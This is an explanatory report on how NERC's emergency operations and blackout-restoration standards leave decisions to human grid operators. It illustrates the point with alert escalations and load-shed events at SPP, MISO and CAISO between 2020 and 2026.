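# Human judgment assumed in NERC emergency operations and system restoration standards

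## The standards, the operators and the plans

The companies that run the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada must follow reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body. Three of these standards, labeled EOP for "emergency preparedness and operations", deal with emergencies and blackouts. EOP-011 covers emergency operations, when supply runs short or equipment nears overload and operators may have to cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. EOP-005 covers restoring power to a blacked-out area, and EOP-006 covers coordinating that work across a region.

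Each of the three standards requires companies to write plans rather than scripting the response itself. The plans settle some steps in advance and leave others to the operator on shift. How much they leave to the operator matters more now that researchers and vendors offer optimization and machine learning tools for choosing which customers to disconnect and in what order to restart a grid after a blackout.

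### Why operators disconnect customers

A power grid stores almost no electricity in its wires. Across each of North America's large interconnected grids the conventional generators turn in step, so that the voltage alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz). When customers draw more power than the turbines feed in, the difference comes out of the energy of motion in the spinning rotors. The rotors slow down, and the frequency falls with them. Just after a sudden shortfall the rate of fall is roughly

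df/dt = −f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

where f₀ is 60 hertz, ΔP is the shortfall, S is the combined rating of the connected generators, and H is the number of seconds for which the rotors' stored energy could supply that full rating. Take a system with 50,000 megawatts of generators and an H of 4 seconds. If it loses 2,000 megawatts of supply, frequency starts to drop by 0.3 hertz every second.

Normally the remaining generators respond within seconds by opening their valves, and reserves fill the gap. If the reserves have run out, frequency keeps falling until protective relays disconnect more generators to prevent damage. That widens the shortfall, and the whole system can collapse.

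Load shedding closes the gap between supply and demand by reducing demand. In automatic underfrequency load shedding (UFLS), relays measure frequency and open the breakers of preselected circuits, block by block, as frequency falls past set values. The first value is commonly a little above 59 hertz. The relays act in a fraction of a second, without any human decision at the time. Undervoltage load shedding (UVLS) works the same way for low voltage, which tends to be a more local problem.

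In manual load shed, an operator decides to disconnect firm load (customers who have not agreed to interruption). This takes minutes and usually happens while frequency is still close to normal. The operator sees reserves running out, or a line that would overload if a neighbouring line failed, and disconnects some load so that the automatic scheme stays intact for a sudden failure. The decision therefore depends partly on a forecast. If the operator waits, the shortage may pass without any outage, or the operator may lose the chance to control it.

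### The organisations and the person at the desk

NERC's power comes from section 215 of the Federal Power Act. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC's) supporting statement for the emergency standards, Congress added the section in August 2005, and FERC certified NERC in 2006 as the body that develops reliability standards. A standard becomes enforceable in the United States once FERC has approved it. NERC then enforces it under FERC's oversight, and FERC can also enforce it independently. Canadian authorities adopt the standards on their own timetables. British Columbia's edition of EOP-005, *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, became mandatory on 1 October 2020, a year and a half after the same version took effect in the United States.

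The standards apply to the Bulk Electric System (BES), meaning the high-voltage network and the large generators, and four kinds of organisation matter most in emergencies. A balancing authority keeps generation and demand equal within its area. A transmission operator runs part of the high-voltage network, switching lines in and out of service and monitoring their loading and voltage. A distribution provider runs the local wires and can disconnect individual circuits, so its staff often carry out orders to shed load. The reliability coordinator has the widest view of a region and the highest operating authority over it. One company can hold several of these roles. PJM, the grid operator for an area from New Jersey to Illinois, is a balancing authority, a transmission operator and a reliability coordinator.

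In all these names, the "operator" or "authority" is a company. NERC's term for the human being is System Operator, which its *Glossary of Terms Used in NERC Reliability Standards* defines as "an individual" at the control center of a balancing authority, transmission operator or reliability coordinator who operates the BES, or directs its operation, in real time. A plain reading of "an individual" excludes computer programs.

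The standards place duties on the company, but individuals take most of the actions in an emergency. The restoration standards connect the two through written plans and training. NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* requires a transmission operator to keep its latest approved restoration plan in its primary and backup control rooms, available to all of its System Operators, and to train them in restoration every year. The definition of System Operator excludes field crews, but crew members with unusual switching tasks under the plan must receive at least two hours of training every two years.

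### What companies must write, and who checks it

The relevant versions are EOP-005-3, NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* and NERC's *EOP-011-4* (2026), as PJM posted it for a meeting on 30 June 2026.

| Standard | What the company must write | Who reviews or approves it | How often | Drill required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOP-011-4, emergency operations | One or more emergency Operating Plans, by each transmission operator and balancing authority | The reliability coordinator reviews each plan within 30 days of receipt | No fixed interval; the company must "maintain" the plan | No |
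| EOP-005-3, restoration | A restoration plan, by each transmission operator | The reliability coordinator approves or disapproves it within 30 days, with reasons (under EOP-006-3) | Review and submission every year; verification at least every five years | Yes, when the reliability coordinator requests participation |
| EOP-006-3, restoration coordination | A restoration plan for the whole area, by each reliability coordinator | Neighbouring reliability coordinators check it for conflicts within 60 days; nobody approves it | Review within 13 months of the last one | Yes, two a year |

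The reliability coordinator has more control over restoration plans, which it must approve, than over emergency plans, which it only reviews. Under Requirement R3 of EOP-011-4, the coordinator checks whether an emergency plan is compatible with other companies' plans and whether it poses a risk to the wider area. If the coordinator finds a problem, the company must address it and resubmit the plan by a date the coordinator sets. The coordinator does not accept or reject the emergency plan as a whole, as it does with a restoration plan. A transmission operator without an approved restoration plan commits a violation in the most severe of four classes.

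To approve a transmission operator's restoration plan under EOP-006-3, the reliability coordinator must determine whether it is "coordinated and compatible" with the coordinator's own plan and those of the other transmission operators. The transmission operator itself must verify that the plan would work, by analysing real events, by simulation or by testing. It must confirm that the blackstart resources (generators that can start without power from the grid) can energize the lines to the next power plants and supply the first loads. It must also check the location and size of the loads it needs to hold voltage and frequency steady, and the capability of the generators it relies on for the same purpose. Neither the coordinator's review nor the operator's verification involves comparing the plan with a better one, so a plan that restores power slowly, or restores one town long before another,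 can pass both.

A transmission operator must seek fresh approval of its restoration plan when a revision "would change its ability to implement" the plan. The operator also makes the first judgment about whether a revision would have that effect. The operator must seek approval within 90 days after identifying an unplanned permanent change to the BES, and before carrying out a planned one.

Auditors look mainly at records. The evidence NERC lists for restoration plans is the dated plan, the documented approval and, after a real blackout, operator logs and voice recordings that show the company implemented the plan. An auditor can use these records to establish that people followed the plan, but the records are much weaker evidence of whether an operator chose well among the options it left open.

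### How the three standards reached their present form

EOP-011 has changed the most. NERC's *EOP-011-1 Emergency Operations* merged three older standards and grouped the duties by type of organisation. Later revisions were largely a response to winter failures. FERC approved version 4 in *Order RD24-1-000*, finding it consistent with key recommendations of a November 2021 report on that February's cold-weather outages. NERC had told FERC that the revision would require transmission operators to consider how load shedding affects the natural gas system, on which many power plants depend. According to Texas RE, which monitors compliance in Texas, version 4 took effect on 1 October 2024, but the compliance schedule treats Part 1.2.5, which covers load shedding, separately.

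NERC has revised the two restoration standards together. FERC's *System Restoration Reliability Standards* (2011) approved version 2 of both. NERC's board adopted version 3 in February 2017, and FERC approved it in January 2018. Under the rule given in Mondaq's *FERC Adopts Updated Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards*, version 3 took effect in the first calendar quarter to begin at least twelve months after FERC's order did, which meant 1 April 2019. A marked-up copy of NERC's *EOP-005-3* shows that the opening requirement used to say a transmission operator must "have" an approved restoration plan and now says it must "develop and implement" one, which makes writing the plan and carrying it out a single duty.

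As of August 2026, there was no known successor to any of the three. PJM was still circulating version 4 of EOP-011 in June. The projects Texas RE reported on in August included new versions of standards on generator models, planning studies and operational studies. A successor could still be adopted in the autumn of 2026, but nothing in those records suggests that one will be.

### Plans, processes and procedures

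NERC's glossary distinguishes three types of operating document by how strictly each binds the reader. An Operating Plan is the least strict and the broadest. It identifies "a group of activities that may be used to achieve some goal" and can contain documents of the other two types. The glossary's example is a company's restoration plan. An Operating Procedure is the strictest. It lists specific steps for specific positions, and the steps "should be followed in the order in which they are presented". The glossary's example is a procedure for taking a particular transmission line out of service.

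An Operating Process lies between them, and it is the type that expressly lets the operator choose among options written in advance. It contains "steps with options that may be selected depending upon Real-time conditions", as in a guideline for controlling high voltage.

The choice of document type shows where NERC expects judgment. EOP-005-3 calls for Operating Processes at three points in a restoration: reconnecting areas that crews have restored, picking up loads needed to stabilize the system, and handing control back to the balancing authority. By contrast, the company that runs a blackstart generator must have "documented procedures" for starting the machine and energizing a bus, the set of conductors to which its circuits connect. NERC does not use its defined term for a procedure there, but the work is clearly different. The steps for starting a known machine stay much the same from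 one blackout to the next, while the right load to pick up next depends on which lines survived, how much generation is running and how the frequency is changing.

NERC specifies more in other standards in the same family. For a solar storm, a transmission operator's document must include "System Operator actions to be initiated based on predetermined conditions", according to FERC's account of EOP-010-1. EOP-008-2 requires companies to have Operating Procedures, the strict type of document, for determining when to activate the backup after losing a control center. Those procedures must state who has the authority to decide. EOP-011-4 requires a plan to set out roles and responsibilities for activating it, but lets the company choose the type of document.

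### Wording that leaves a choice

Much of the discretion in EOP-011-4 comes from a few short phrases, and different people exercise it at different times. The list of what a transmission operator's emergency plan must contain begins with the words "as applicable" and includes recalling transmission lines and generators from maintenance, reconfiguring the network, redispatching generation (changing how much each plant produces) and shedding load. The people who write the plan decide which of these apply to their system, long before any emergency. The standard also requires identifying and prioritizing critical natural gas loads "as defined by the Applicable Entity", so the company itself decides which loads qualify.

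"Adequate" works differently because it sets a goal without a measure. A plan must provide for manual load shedding that staff can carry out "in a timeframe adequate for mitigating the Emergency", but the standard gives no number of minutes. A planner has to imagine the emergency to decide how fast is fast enough, and the answer for a slow evening shortage differs from the answer for a line about to overload. The phrase was already in the older load-shedding provision, which was a single sentence, and it remains in Version 4, which has five separate parts on the subject.

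The phrase "where warranted by system conditions" gives the operator the most discretion. A plan must limit the manual switching-off of circuits that have automatic relays to situations that meet this description, because a relay has nothing left to disconnect when frequency plunges if an operator has already switched off its circuit. Yet in a deep shortage the operator may run out of other circuits. A company can write guidance on how to recognize that point, but someone has to look at the state of the grid and decide whether it has been reached.

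The restoration standard, EOP-005-3, also uses an open-ended phrase to define when its requirement ends. A transmission operator must carry out its restoration plan until the decision about which customers to reconnect next is "not driven by the need to control frequency or voltage". Early in a restoration, operators reconnect customers because the generators need steady demand to run against, but later they can do it simply to give customers power. No meter reading shows when this change has happened, so an operator has to recognise it. After that, the standard gives no rule for which customers to reconnect next.

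FERC sometimes rejects loose wording. In June 2024 it approved EOP-012-2, a standard on preparing generators for extreme cold, but ordered NERC to rewrite the part that lets a plant's owner declare a constraint that excuses it from some measures. FERC told NERC to replace expressions such as "reasonable cost" and "good business practices" with "objective, unambiguous, and auditable terms". Earlier that year it had approved EOP-011-4, which contains "adequate" and "where warranted by system conditions". FERC probably treated the two standards differently because a plant owner who pleads cost has months to document the claim and a financial interest in making it, while a System Operator short of power has minutes and faces a combination of failures that planners may never have considered.

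## How an energy emergency is declared and escalated

When a balancing authority runs short of energy, its reliability coordinator announces the shortage with an Energy Emergency Alert (EEA). Attachment 1 of EOP-011-4 sets out three alert levels and the circumstances and duties for each. An alert shows neighbouring companies how serious the shortage is, so that they can offer power. It also shows how close the balancing authority is to disconnecting customers.

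Only a reliability coordinator may initiate an alert, either on its own initiative or at the balancing authority's request. Under Requirement R6, it must declare one when a balancing authority in its area faces "a potential or actual Energy Emergency". NERC's glossary defines an Energy Emergency as a condition in which a company has exhausted its other options and can no longer meet its expected load. A person has to decide when a shortage has become "potential", and Attachment 1 gives no lead time or probability for that decision. The coordinator also chooses the alert level and "need not proceed through the alerts sequentially".

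### The three levels

At EEA 1 the balancing authority has committed all its available generation to firm load, firm sales and reserves. It has also stopped the wholesale sales it is free to interrupt, apart from those it could recall to cover its reserves. It "is concerned" about sustaining its contingency reserves, the capacity it holds ready to replace a sudden loss such as a large power plant tripping. An auditor can check the generators and the sales against records, but concern is harder to check, and two shifts looking at the same figures could reasonably differ. When the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, declared an EEA 1 in August 2024, it still had enough generation for demand and all its reserves. SPP (2024) explained that worsening conditions could put those reserves at risk.

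At EEA 2, the balancing authority can no longer provide its expected energy requirements but still holds its minimum contingency reserves. It has put its emergency plan into effect, which may include public appeals to use less power. It must tell other companies what it needs and update its reliability coordinator at least every hour. The coordinator passes the information on and asks transmission operators whether they can return to service any line that would let more power in.

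Before it requests an EEA 3, the balancing authority must use all its resources, which includes calling on customers who have agreed to reduce demand and running every generator that can start "in the time frame of the Emergency". The operator must therefore estimate how long the emergency will last. A plant that takes six hours to start could help a great deal in a cold spell of several days, but not in a shortage that will end at sunset.

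EEA 3 means that the balancing authority cannot meet its minimum contingency reserve requirement. NERC's heading for the level describes the interruption of firm load as imminent or in progress, but the standard does not require load shedding. The balancing authority must take "whatever actions are necessary to mitigate any undue risk to the Interconnection", and these "may include Load shedding". An operator can instead use the reserves to serve customers and hope that no large generator fails before demand drops. If one fails, automatic relays may disconnect customers anyway. Attachment 1 has no formula for deciding when the risk of doing this becomes an "undue risk".

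At this level, the reliability coordinator can also consider raising the limits on transmission lines so that more power reaches the area that is short, but only if the transmission operator whose equipment would carry the extra load agrees. By raising the limits, both accept more risk to the lines to reduce the risk to supply.

Declaring EEA 1 depends more on judgment than moving from EEA 2 to EEA 3, because EEA 1 has no numerical threshold. The threshold between EEA 2 and EEA 3 is the balancing authority's minimum contingency reserve. Attachment 1 does not give a figure for this reserve, but each balancing authority calculates its own under a separate NERC standard, chiefly from the largest single loss it could suffer.

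An alert ends when the balancing authority can again meet its load and operating reserve requirements and asks the coordinator to terminate the alert. NERC sets no minimum duration, so someone has to decide whether, for example, reserves that recovered ten minutes ago will last through the evening.

### Regional rules with numbers

Some grid operators attach figures of their own to the levels. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, raised its figures in 2023. Voice of Denton's *ERCOT updates emergency reserve requirements* reported the new minimum for EEA 3 as 1,500 megawatts, with increases for the other two levels. The revised triggers were these:

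| Level | Operating reserves | Frequency, as a separate ground |
|---|---|---|
| EEA 1 | Below 2,500 MW, with no recovery expected within 30 minutes | None |
| EEA 2 | Below 2,000 MW, with no recovery expected within 30 minutes | Average below 59.91 hertz for 15 minutes in a row |
| EEA 3 | ERCOT cannot keep them above 1,500 MW | Average below 59.91 hertz for 20 minutes in a row |

These figures replace the operator's concern with a measurement, but the 30-minute condition still requires a forecast. If reserves fall to 2,400 megawatts at seven in the evening as solar output fades, whether that is an EEA 1 depends on what the operator expects of demand, wind and generators now starting up. The reserve figure is also partly an estimate, because it relies on what power plants report they could produce. A grid-wide total does not show whether the power could reach the place that needs it.

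The frequency triggers need no forecast, but they come late. By the time frequency has averaged below 59.91 hertz for 15 minutes, the grid has already been short of power for that long.

People at ERCOT also had to use judgment to choose the figures, though they had time to deliberate and could let others challenge the choice. Woody Rickerson, ERCOT's chief operating officer, said the company raised the figures because the mix of generation had changed and the higher levels better represented what the system needs in an emergency. A single megawatt figure for the whole continent would make little sense, because 1,500 megawatts is a thin margin in Texas, where demand can exceed 80,000 megawatts, but is more than the total demand some balancing authorities serve.

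SPP's public definitions contain no figures. SPP's *Current Grid Conditions* (2025) defines EEA 3 as meaning that SPP is carrying less than its required reserves, has called on the group of utilities it shares reserves with, and "foresees or has implemented" the interruption of firm load. PJM ties EEA 1 to one of its own alerts, and PJM (2026) listed five of these alerts in its summary for July 2026. PJM normally issues that alert at least a day ahead, so an EEA 1 there is often a forecast for the next day, while elsewhere it can mean a problem within the hour. California's grid operator used its own numbered stages until it switched to NERC's levels in 2022.

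### The Southwest Power Pool on 20 July 2026

Earlier in 2026, SPP had extended its territory into the Western Interconnection, the separate grid that covers the western states. On 19 July it issued a "conservative operations advisory" for the new area, citing possible high demand, low wind output and more generator failures. In the version that took effect at 11 a.m. central time the next day, reproduced in NMPP Energy's *SPP Declares Conservative Operations Advisory for the West Balancing Authority (BA) area*, SPP still classed conditions as stable and did not ask the public to do anything.

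By 4:38 that afternoon the area was at EEA 1, and 29 minutes later it was at EEA 3, according to *Southwest Power Pool narrowly avoids blackouts* (Montalbano, 2026), a timeline written for the Independence Institute, a Colorado think tank. In February 2021, ERCOT took just over an hour to go from EEA 1 to EEA 3. SPP apparently skipped EEA 2 on the way up. The federal order issued that night lists "EEA Levels 3 and 2" in that sequence, and news accounts mention no intermediate step.

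McLaughlin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Grid operator in US central states warns of potential rolling blackouts* that several power plants had tripped unexpectedly during a heat wave. Montalbano, citing the trade publication RTO Insider, added that a 250-megawatt coal plant went offline just as solar output fell and demand peaked. Early reports said the alert covered 14 states, but FOX 4's *Regional electric grid operator warns electric partners in five western US states* corrected the number to five: Wyoming, Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico.

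SPP drew on its reserves and ordered no outages. A Colorado utility, the Platte River Power Authority, asked customers in four cities to cut their electricity use until 9 p.m. SPP lowered the alert in steps over the evening, and by about 10 p.m. the area was back under the advisory it had started the day with.

SPP's operators had taken the risk that EEA 3 permits, and no customer lost power to a load-shed order. That outcome alone is weak evidence that they judged the risk well. The news accounts don't include the lowest level that reserves reached, so an outsider cannot tell whether the operators had room to spare or were lucky. SPP is both the balancing authority and the reliability coordinator for the area, so it would both request and grant an EEA 3, and no second organisation had to agree that the other options were exhausted.

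SPP also asked for federal help. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Secretary of Energy can order power plants to run in an emergency, even if they would exceed environmental limits. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-36* (2026) took effect at 11:59 p.m. eastern time on 20 July, hours after the alert had eased, and lasted one day. It allowed SPP to call on named power plants and on customers' backup generators, except those at places such as hospitals, emergency call centers and water treatment works.

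The Secretary let SPP decide whether to use the backup generators "as a last resort before declaring" an EEA 3 or during one. Using them during one is slightly at odds with Attachment 1, which requires a balancing authority to use all available resources before it requests that level. Under a strict reading, backup generators that an order has made available should already be running by then.

The Department of Energy issued a second order, *Order No. 202-26-37* (2026), on 26 July after SPP requested one verbally. The Secretary found that an emergency existed in both of SPP's areas and gave SPP access until 3 August to backup generators at sites including data centers. SPP had ended an EEA 2 in the western area two days earlier, and the eastern area was only under a "resource advisory", which SPP counts as normal operating conditions. An emergency under the Federal Power Act can therefore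 exist where no reliability coordinator has declared one under EOP-011-4. The order permitted use of the generators in advance but left SPP's operators to decide whether to use them. An SPP spokesperson told Micek (2026) on 27 July that the company had not yet dispatched any generation under the order.

### Load shed without an alert

The three EEA levels measure a shortage of energy. Operators can also shed load to protect a line, without a prior EEA, when there may be plenty of generation elsewhere. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) gives its System Operators authority to act in real time, "up to and including shedding firm load", when flows exceed an operating limit.

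The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), whose territory runs from Manitoba to Louisiana, used this kind of authority on Sunday, 25 May 2025. The area around New Orleans is a load pocket, meaning it depends heavily on local power plants and a few large lines. According to MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), a presentation to Louisiana's utility regulator, a tornado in March had put one of the four major lines out of service. Four generating units, totalling 2,654 megawatts, were down for maintenance that MISO had approved. Eight more, totalling 3,867 megawatts, were offline unexpectedly, and several days of rising heat had pushed up demand.

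At 4:00 p.m. a study showed that if a certain 500-kilovolt line failed, the effect on a smaller line could start a chain of failures. Operators were responding to a simulated failure of the larger line, which was still in service. They usually work this way in this kind of emergency because a cascade may move too fast to stop once it begins. The study had identified an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit, a limit whose violation could lead to instability or cascading outages. MISO told the regulators that NERC's standards require a remedy within 30 minutes.

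At 4:21 MISO ordered the utility Entergy to shed 500 megawatts. At 4:30, just as the half hour ran out, it ordered another utility, Cleco, to shed 100. MISO ended the emergency at 8 p.m. Around 100,000 customers had lost power.

MISO stressed to the regulators that this was a transmission emergency, which "happens very quickly with no public declarations", and that a shortage of generation would have come with advisories and alerts. That contrast is fair for the final half hour, but the damaged line and the maintenance outages dated from March, and MISO had been discussing the difficult conditions with local operators since Friday. MISO and the local operators had some warning of trouble, though they could not know it would end in load shed, and they had no established way to pass that warning to the public. RTO Insider's *MISO Says Public Communication Needs Work After NOLA Load Shed* (2025)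 reported that MISO conceded to its board that it should have done more to convey the danger it perceived.

Louisiana's regulators also questioned the decision itself. Eric Skrmetta, a member of the state's Public Service Commission, told The Center Square that MISO would receive subpoenas, and suggested that it had broken its own protocol by failing to interrupt industrial customers first. In an energy emergency, Attachment 1 puts agreed reductions in demand ahead of EEA 3. A transmission emergency leaves less time for these steps, and an industrial customer's reduction helps only if the plant is in the right place and can stop within minutes. MISO told the Jefferson Parish Council, as KMEZ reported, that the order was a last resort and that operators had looked for other solutions first. This general defence did not establish whether there were enough such plants around New Orleans that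 afternoon.

In *A message to customers in South Louisiana*, Entergy acknowledged that it had not carried out the outage satisfactorily.

MISO told the regulators that it was considering whether any part of its energy shortage procedures could apply to transmission emergencies. An early public warning would have to go out while every line was still within its limits, based on an operator's judgment that one more failure could force load shedding. Operators would need to decide how much concern justifies a warning, much as they do at EEA 1, and many warnings would not be followed by a failure.

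## California's rotating outages of August 2020

At EEA 3, the highest alert level, an operator short of power can either use its reserves or preserve them by disconnecting customers. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), the balancing authority for about 80 percent of California and a small part of Nevada, chose to disconnect customers on two consecutive evenings in August 2020. It had not ordered outages for a system-wide shortage since 2001.

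The *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020) by CAISO, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) and the California Energy Commission (CEC) attributed the outages to three factors. Heat across the West pushed demand beyond what planners had provided for. Planning targets had not secured enough supply for the early evening, when solar output fades, and some day-ahead market practices made the shortage worse. The final report, which the three bodies announced in *CAISO, CPUC, CEC Issue Final Report* (2021), confirmed these findings.

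### The two evenings

At the time, CAISO used its own emergency scale, but it defined Stages 2 and 3 in nearly the same words as NERC's EEA 2 and EEA 3.

On Friday 14 August, the Blythe power plant in Riverside County failed at 2:57 p.m. while producing 475 megawatts. Operators replaced the lost power from their contingency reserves. At 3:25 CAISO declared Stage 2, effective from 3:20, based on a forecast of several hours of shortage, according to Phipps's presentation to CAISO's board, *Briefing on system operations*. At about 5 p.m. operators called on about 800 megawatts of emergency demand response from customers who had agreed to cut their use. Operators had waited for the hours of greatest need because the programs limit how often and for how long they can be used.

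Demand peaked at 4:56 p.m., but the system was tightest about two hours later, because solar output was falling faster than demand. At 6:38 CAISO declared a Stage 3 emergency and ordered two successive 500-megawatt blocks of load shed. It began restoring power at 7:40.

On Saturday, storm clouds cut solar output by more than 1,900 megawatts between 2 and 3 p.m. This time operators called on the demand response immediately. Wind output fell by 1,200 megawatts in the hour before 6:12. A minute later, output from the Panoche Energy Center in Fresno County dropped from about 394 megawatts to 146. CAISO declared Stage 2 at 6:16 and Stage 3 at 6:28, and ordered about 500 megawatts of load shed. Wind output then recovered by more than 500 megawatts, and at 6:48 CAISO ordered all the load restored.

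CAISO's *Outage report* (2020) explains that Panoche reduced its output because of an erroneous dispatch instruction, not a breakdown. The instruction came from the plant's scheduling coordinator, the firm that handles its bids and schedules, and CAISO learned of the error from the coordinator afterwards. In its first public account, *ISO requested power outages following Stage 3 Emergency declaration* (2020), CAISO had blamed the loss of a 470-megawatt plant, nearly twice the actual reduction. The mistake removed about half as much power as CAISO then shed, so it may have tipped the system into Stage 3. But over the previous hour wind output had fallen by nearly five times as much as Panoche's, and reserves had been thin since the afternoon.

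The utilities shed more than CAISO ordered, and one of them kept customers off for much longer:

| | 14 August | 15 August |
|---|---|---|
| CAISO's order | 1,000 MW in two blocks, about an hour | 500 MW, 20 minutes |
| Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) | 300,600 customers, 588 MW, about 150 minutes | 234,000 customers, 459 MW, about 90 minutes |
| Southern California Edison | 132,000 customers, 400 MW, 63 minutes | 70,000 customers, 200 MW, 8 minutes |
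| San Diego Gas & Electric | 59,000 customers, 84 MW, about 15–60 minutes | 17,000 customers, 39 MW, about 15–60 minutes |
| Total | 491,600 customers, 1,072 MW | 321,000 customers, 698 MW |

PG&E's procedure for rotating outages needs more than ten minutes' warning, and CAISO gave it less. PG&E instead used its protocol for operating instructions, under which field crews had to switch and restore circuits by hand. PG&E knew that an order might come, because CAISO had discussed possible load shedding with the utilities on both mornings, but it did not get a specific warning early enough to use the rotating outage procedure. To give that warning, CAISO's operators would have had to commit to the outage, at least provisionally, before they were sure they needed it.

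### Cutting customers to keep reserves

When CAISO declared Stage 3, all its generation was online, but some of it was deliberately running below full output. The Department of Market Monitoring, CAISO's internal but independent market monitor, found in its *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020) that the market procured around 2,800 megawatts of reserves and related services during the hours of load shedding. This was more than two and a half times the load shed on the worse of the two evenings.

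The regional reserve standard requires a balancing authority in the West to hold contingency reserves equal to the greater of its largest possible single loss and the sum of 3 percent of load and 3 percent of generation. For CAISO this usually comes to about 6 percent of load, or about 2,800 megawatts at the 14 August peak of about 46,750 megawatts.

Operators had already counted some firm load as reserve, which the rules allow. Part of the reserve requirement can be "non-spinning" reserve, which must be available within ten minutes and can include firm load that a utility can disconnect in that time. On both days CAISO asked the three big utilities to designate about 500 megawatts of such load, and later another 500, with each block freeing the same amount of generation to serve customers. CAISO could not substitute load for spinning reserve, which comes from generators already running that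 can raise their output automatically. CAISO, CPUC and CEC gave the shortage of spinning reserve as the reason for shedding load.

They argued that, without spinning reserve, the sudden loss of a major source could have caused uncontrolled load shedding and destabilized the rest of the Western grid. CAISO's largest such source is usually either the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant or the Pacific DC Intertie, a long-distance line from the Northwest. On 14 August two wildfires were burning near the intertie, which made its loss more likely than usual. Customers in other states would also have borne part of any damage if CAISO had taken that risk to avoid cutting off its own customers.

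There is good reason to doubt that shedding load was the only defensible choice. Six balancing authorities reached EEA 3 during the heat wave, but only CAISO shed load, according to the *August 2020 Heatwave Event Analysis Report* (2021) by WECC, which oversees grid reliability in the West. Some of the others may have been less short of power, and several entities told WECC they had been one failure away from shedding. But WECC also found that balancing authorities interpreted the reserve standard differently. Some were unsure whether they could use contingency reserves in an energy emergency to cover an ordinary shortage rather than a sudden loss. Two operators with the same shortage could therefore act differently, each believing the standard required it.

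The standard lets reserves fall below the minimum for the first 60 minutes after an event that requires their use. On Friday that hour ended before 4 p.m., long before CAISO began shedding load. On Saturday CAISO shed load only 15 minutes after Panoche's output dropped, but the drop was a mistaken ramp-down, and it is doubtful whether that would count as such an event.

The standard had required spinning reserve to make up half of the minimum reserve, but that rule had been suspended for a field trial since May 2017. One balancing authority told WECC that it was still following the rule in August 2020. WECC did not name it, but if it was CAISO, the rules allowed its operators to count more firm load as reserve than they did. Doing so would still have been physically risky, because frequency can collapse in seconds and a utility may need ten minutes to disconnect load on request.

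Whether shedding load saved energy on average depended heavily on the chance of a disastrous loss. On 14 August CAISO's order withheld about 1,000 megawatt-hours from customers. If the chance of disaster during that hour was 1 in 1,000, a rough calculation suggests that shedding would save energy on average only if the disaster would have deprived customers of more than a million megawatt-hours, which is most of a day without power for everyone CAISO serves. If the fires raised the chance to 1 in 100, the threshold would fall to a blackout of a little over two hours. An operator could hardly have told these two probabilities apart. They are only illustrative, and the calculation understates the case for shedding, because a total blackout does more harm per megawatt-hour than short rotating outages.

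No such loss occurred while customers were without power, and on Saturday the wind came back within 20 minutes. The second outage looks avoidable in hindsight, but the operators had just watched wind output fall for an hour and had no good reason to expect it to recover.

### Exports and public appeals

Power was leaving CAISO's area while CAISO was cutting off customers. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring counted almost 3,000 megawatts of exports between 6 and 7 p.m. on 14 August, excluding power that was only passing through and exports tied to plants with no commitments to California. CAISO curtailed only about 90 megawatts of exports that day and 30 the next.

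The market software gave these exports their priority. After the day-ahead market closes, CAISO runs a second process to check that it has enough physical supply for its own forecast demand. The software passed exports through this check even when supply fell short, and the real-time market then ranked them above CAISO's own customers. The monitor had understood from CAISO's tariff and manuals that such exports ranked below local load. If the software had marked some exports for cutting in its advance runs, operators would have had an early warning and time to discuss with neighboring areas which area's customers should go short. Instead, the software's ranking largely determined the outcome before operators could consider it.

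Cutting 3,000 megawatts of exports might not have prevented the outages. A separate real-time market was bringing in an average of 1,346 megawatts during the load shedding on Friday and 530 on Saturday, much of it from the same southwestern areas that were buying the exports. Those areas were also in the heat wave and might have sent less power if CAISO had stopped exporting to them. The monitor accepted that curtailing exports can hurt both sides, and recommended that balancing areas across the West agree on common rules. CAISO changed the software on 5 September and shed no load during that hot holiday weekend.

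CAISO had also avoided outages from 17 to 19 August, when it expected even higher demand than on the two days of load shedding. The governor had declared a state of emergency on 16 August, and officials urged people to use less power. Peak demand was as much as 4,000 megawatts below the day-ahead forecasts. CAISO had also issued a public appeal for Friday 14 August, but it had no paid advertising for such appeals, and its Twitter account for them had 8,000 followers. The comparison is imperfect, because forecasts can be wrong for other reasons and people had already been through two evenings of outages. But the difference was several times the load that CAISO had shed, so a more forceful appeal on 13 August might have spared some customers from the outages.

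### Why CAISO gave up its stages

CAISO had used its own system of alerts, warnings and stages since 1998, and its staff had to translate these into EEA levels for the reliability coordinator and neighboring balancing authorities. Johnstone, CAISO's director of operational readiness, explained in *Background on new grid emergency notifications* that a "Warning", the step before Stage 1, could correspond to either EEA 1 or EEA 2. If the reliability coordinator treated it as EEA 2, neighbors would start offering emergency energy before CAISO's operators were ready to accept it under their procedures.

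The mismatch did little harm while emergencies were rare. CAISO declared none of its three stages from 2008 to 2019. In August 2020, operators had to spend time during the emergency working out the matching EEA level with the coordinator, then explaining to neighbors what help they needed. In 2021, a large utility told its customers that rotating outages were possible because CAISO had issued a warning, although CAISO was not forecasting a shortage.

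CAISO switched to the EEA levels on 1 May 2022 to establish "seamless communications" with its partners, giving operators across the West a common vocabulary (*California ISO adopts new grid emergency notifications*, 2022). The switch also changed what the highest level meant for California's utilities. When CAISO declared a Stage 3 emergency in August 2020, it announced that the emergency "initiates rotating outages throughout the state" (*Stage 3 Emergency Declared*, 2020). Cal Advocates (2022), the state's advocate for utility customers, explained that under the new system utilities at EEA 3 first "arm" firm load, or prepare to disconnect it. CAISO still has several other steps to try before it orders them to disconnect the load.

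### The mistaken outages of 6 September 2022

The first EEA 3 under the new system came four months later, during another heat wave. Demand reached a record 52,061 megawatts that day, Utility Dive reported. CAISO declared EEA 3 at 5:17 p.m. and told utilities to "stand by for operating instructions", according to the notice reproduced in Eye Report Press Yucaipa's *Cal ISO Issues Stage 3 Power Emergency* (2022). It ended the alert at 8 p.m. without ordering any outages, and gave customers' conservation much of the credit.

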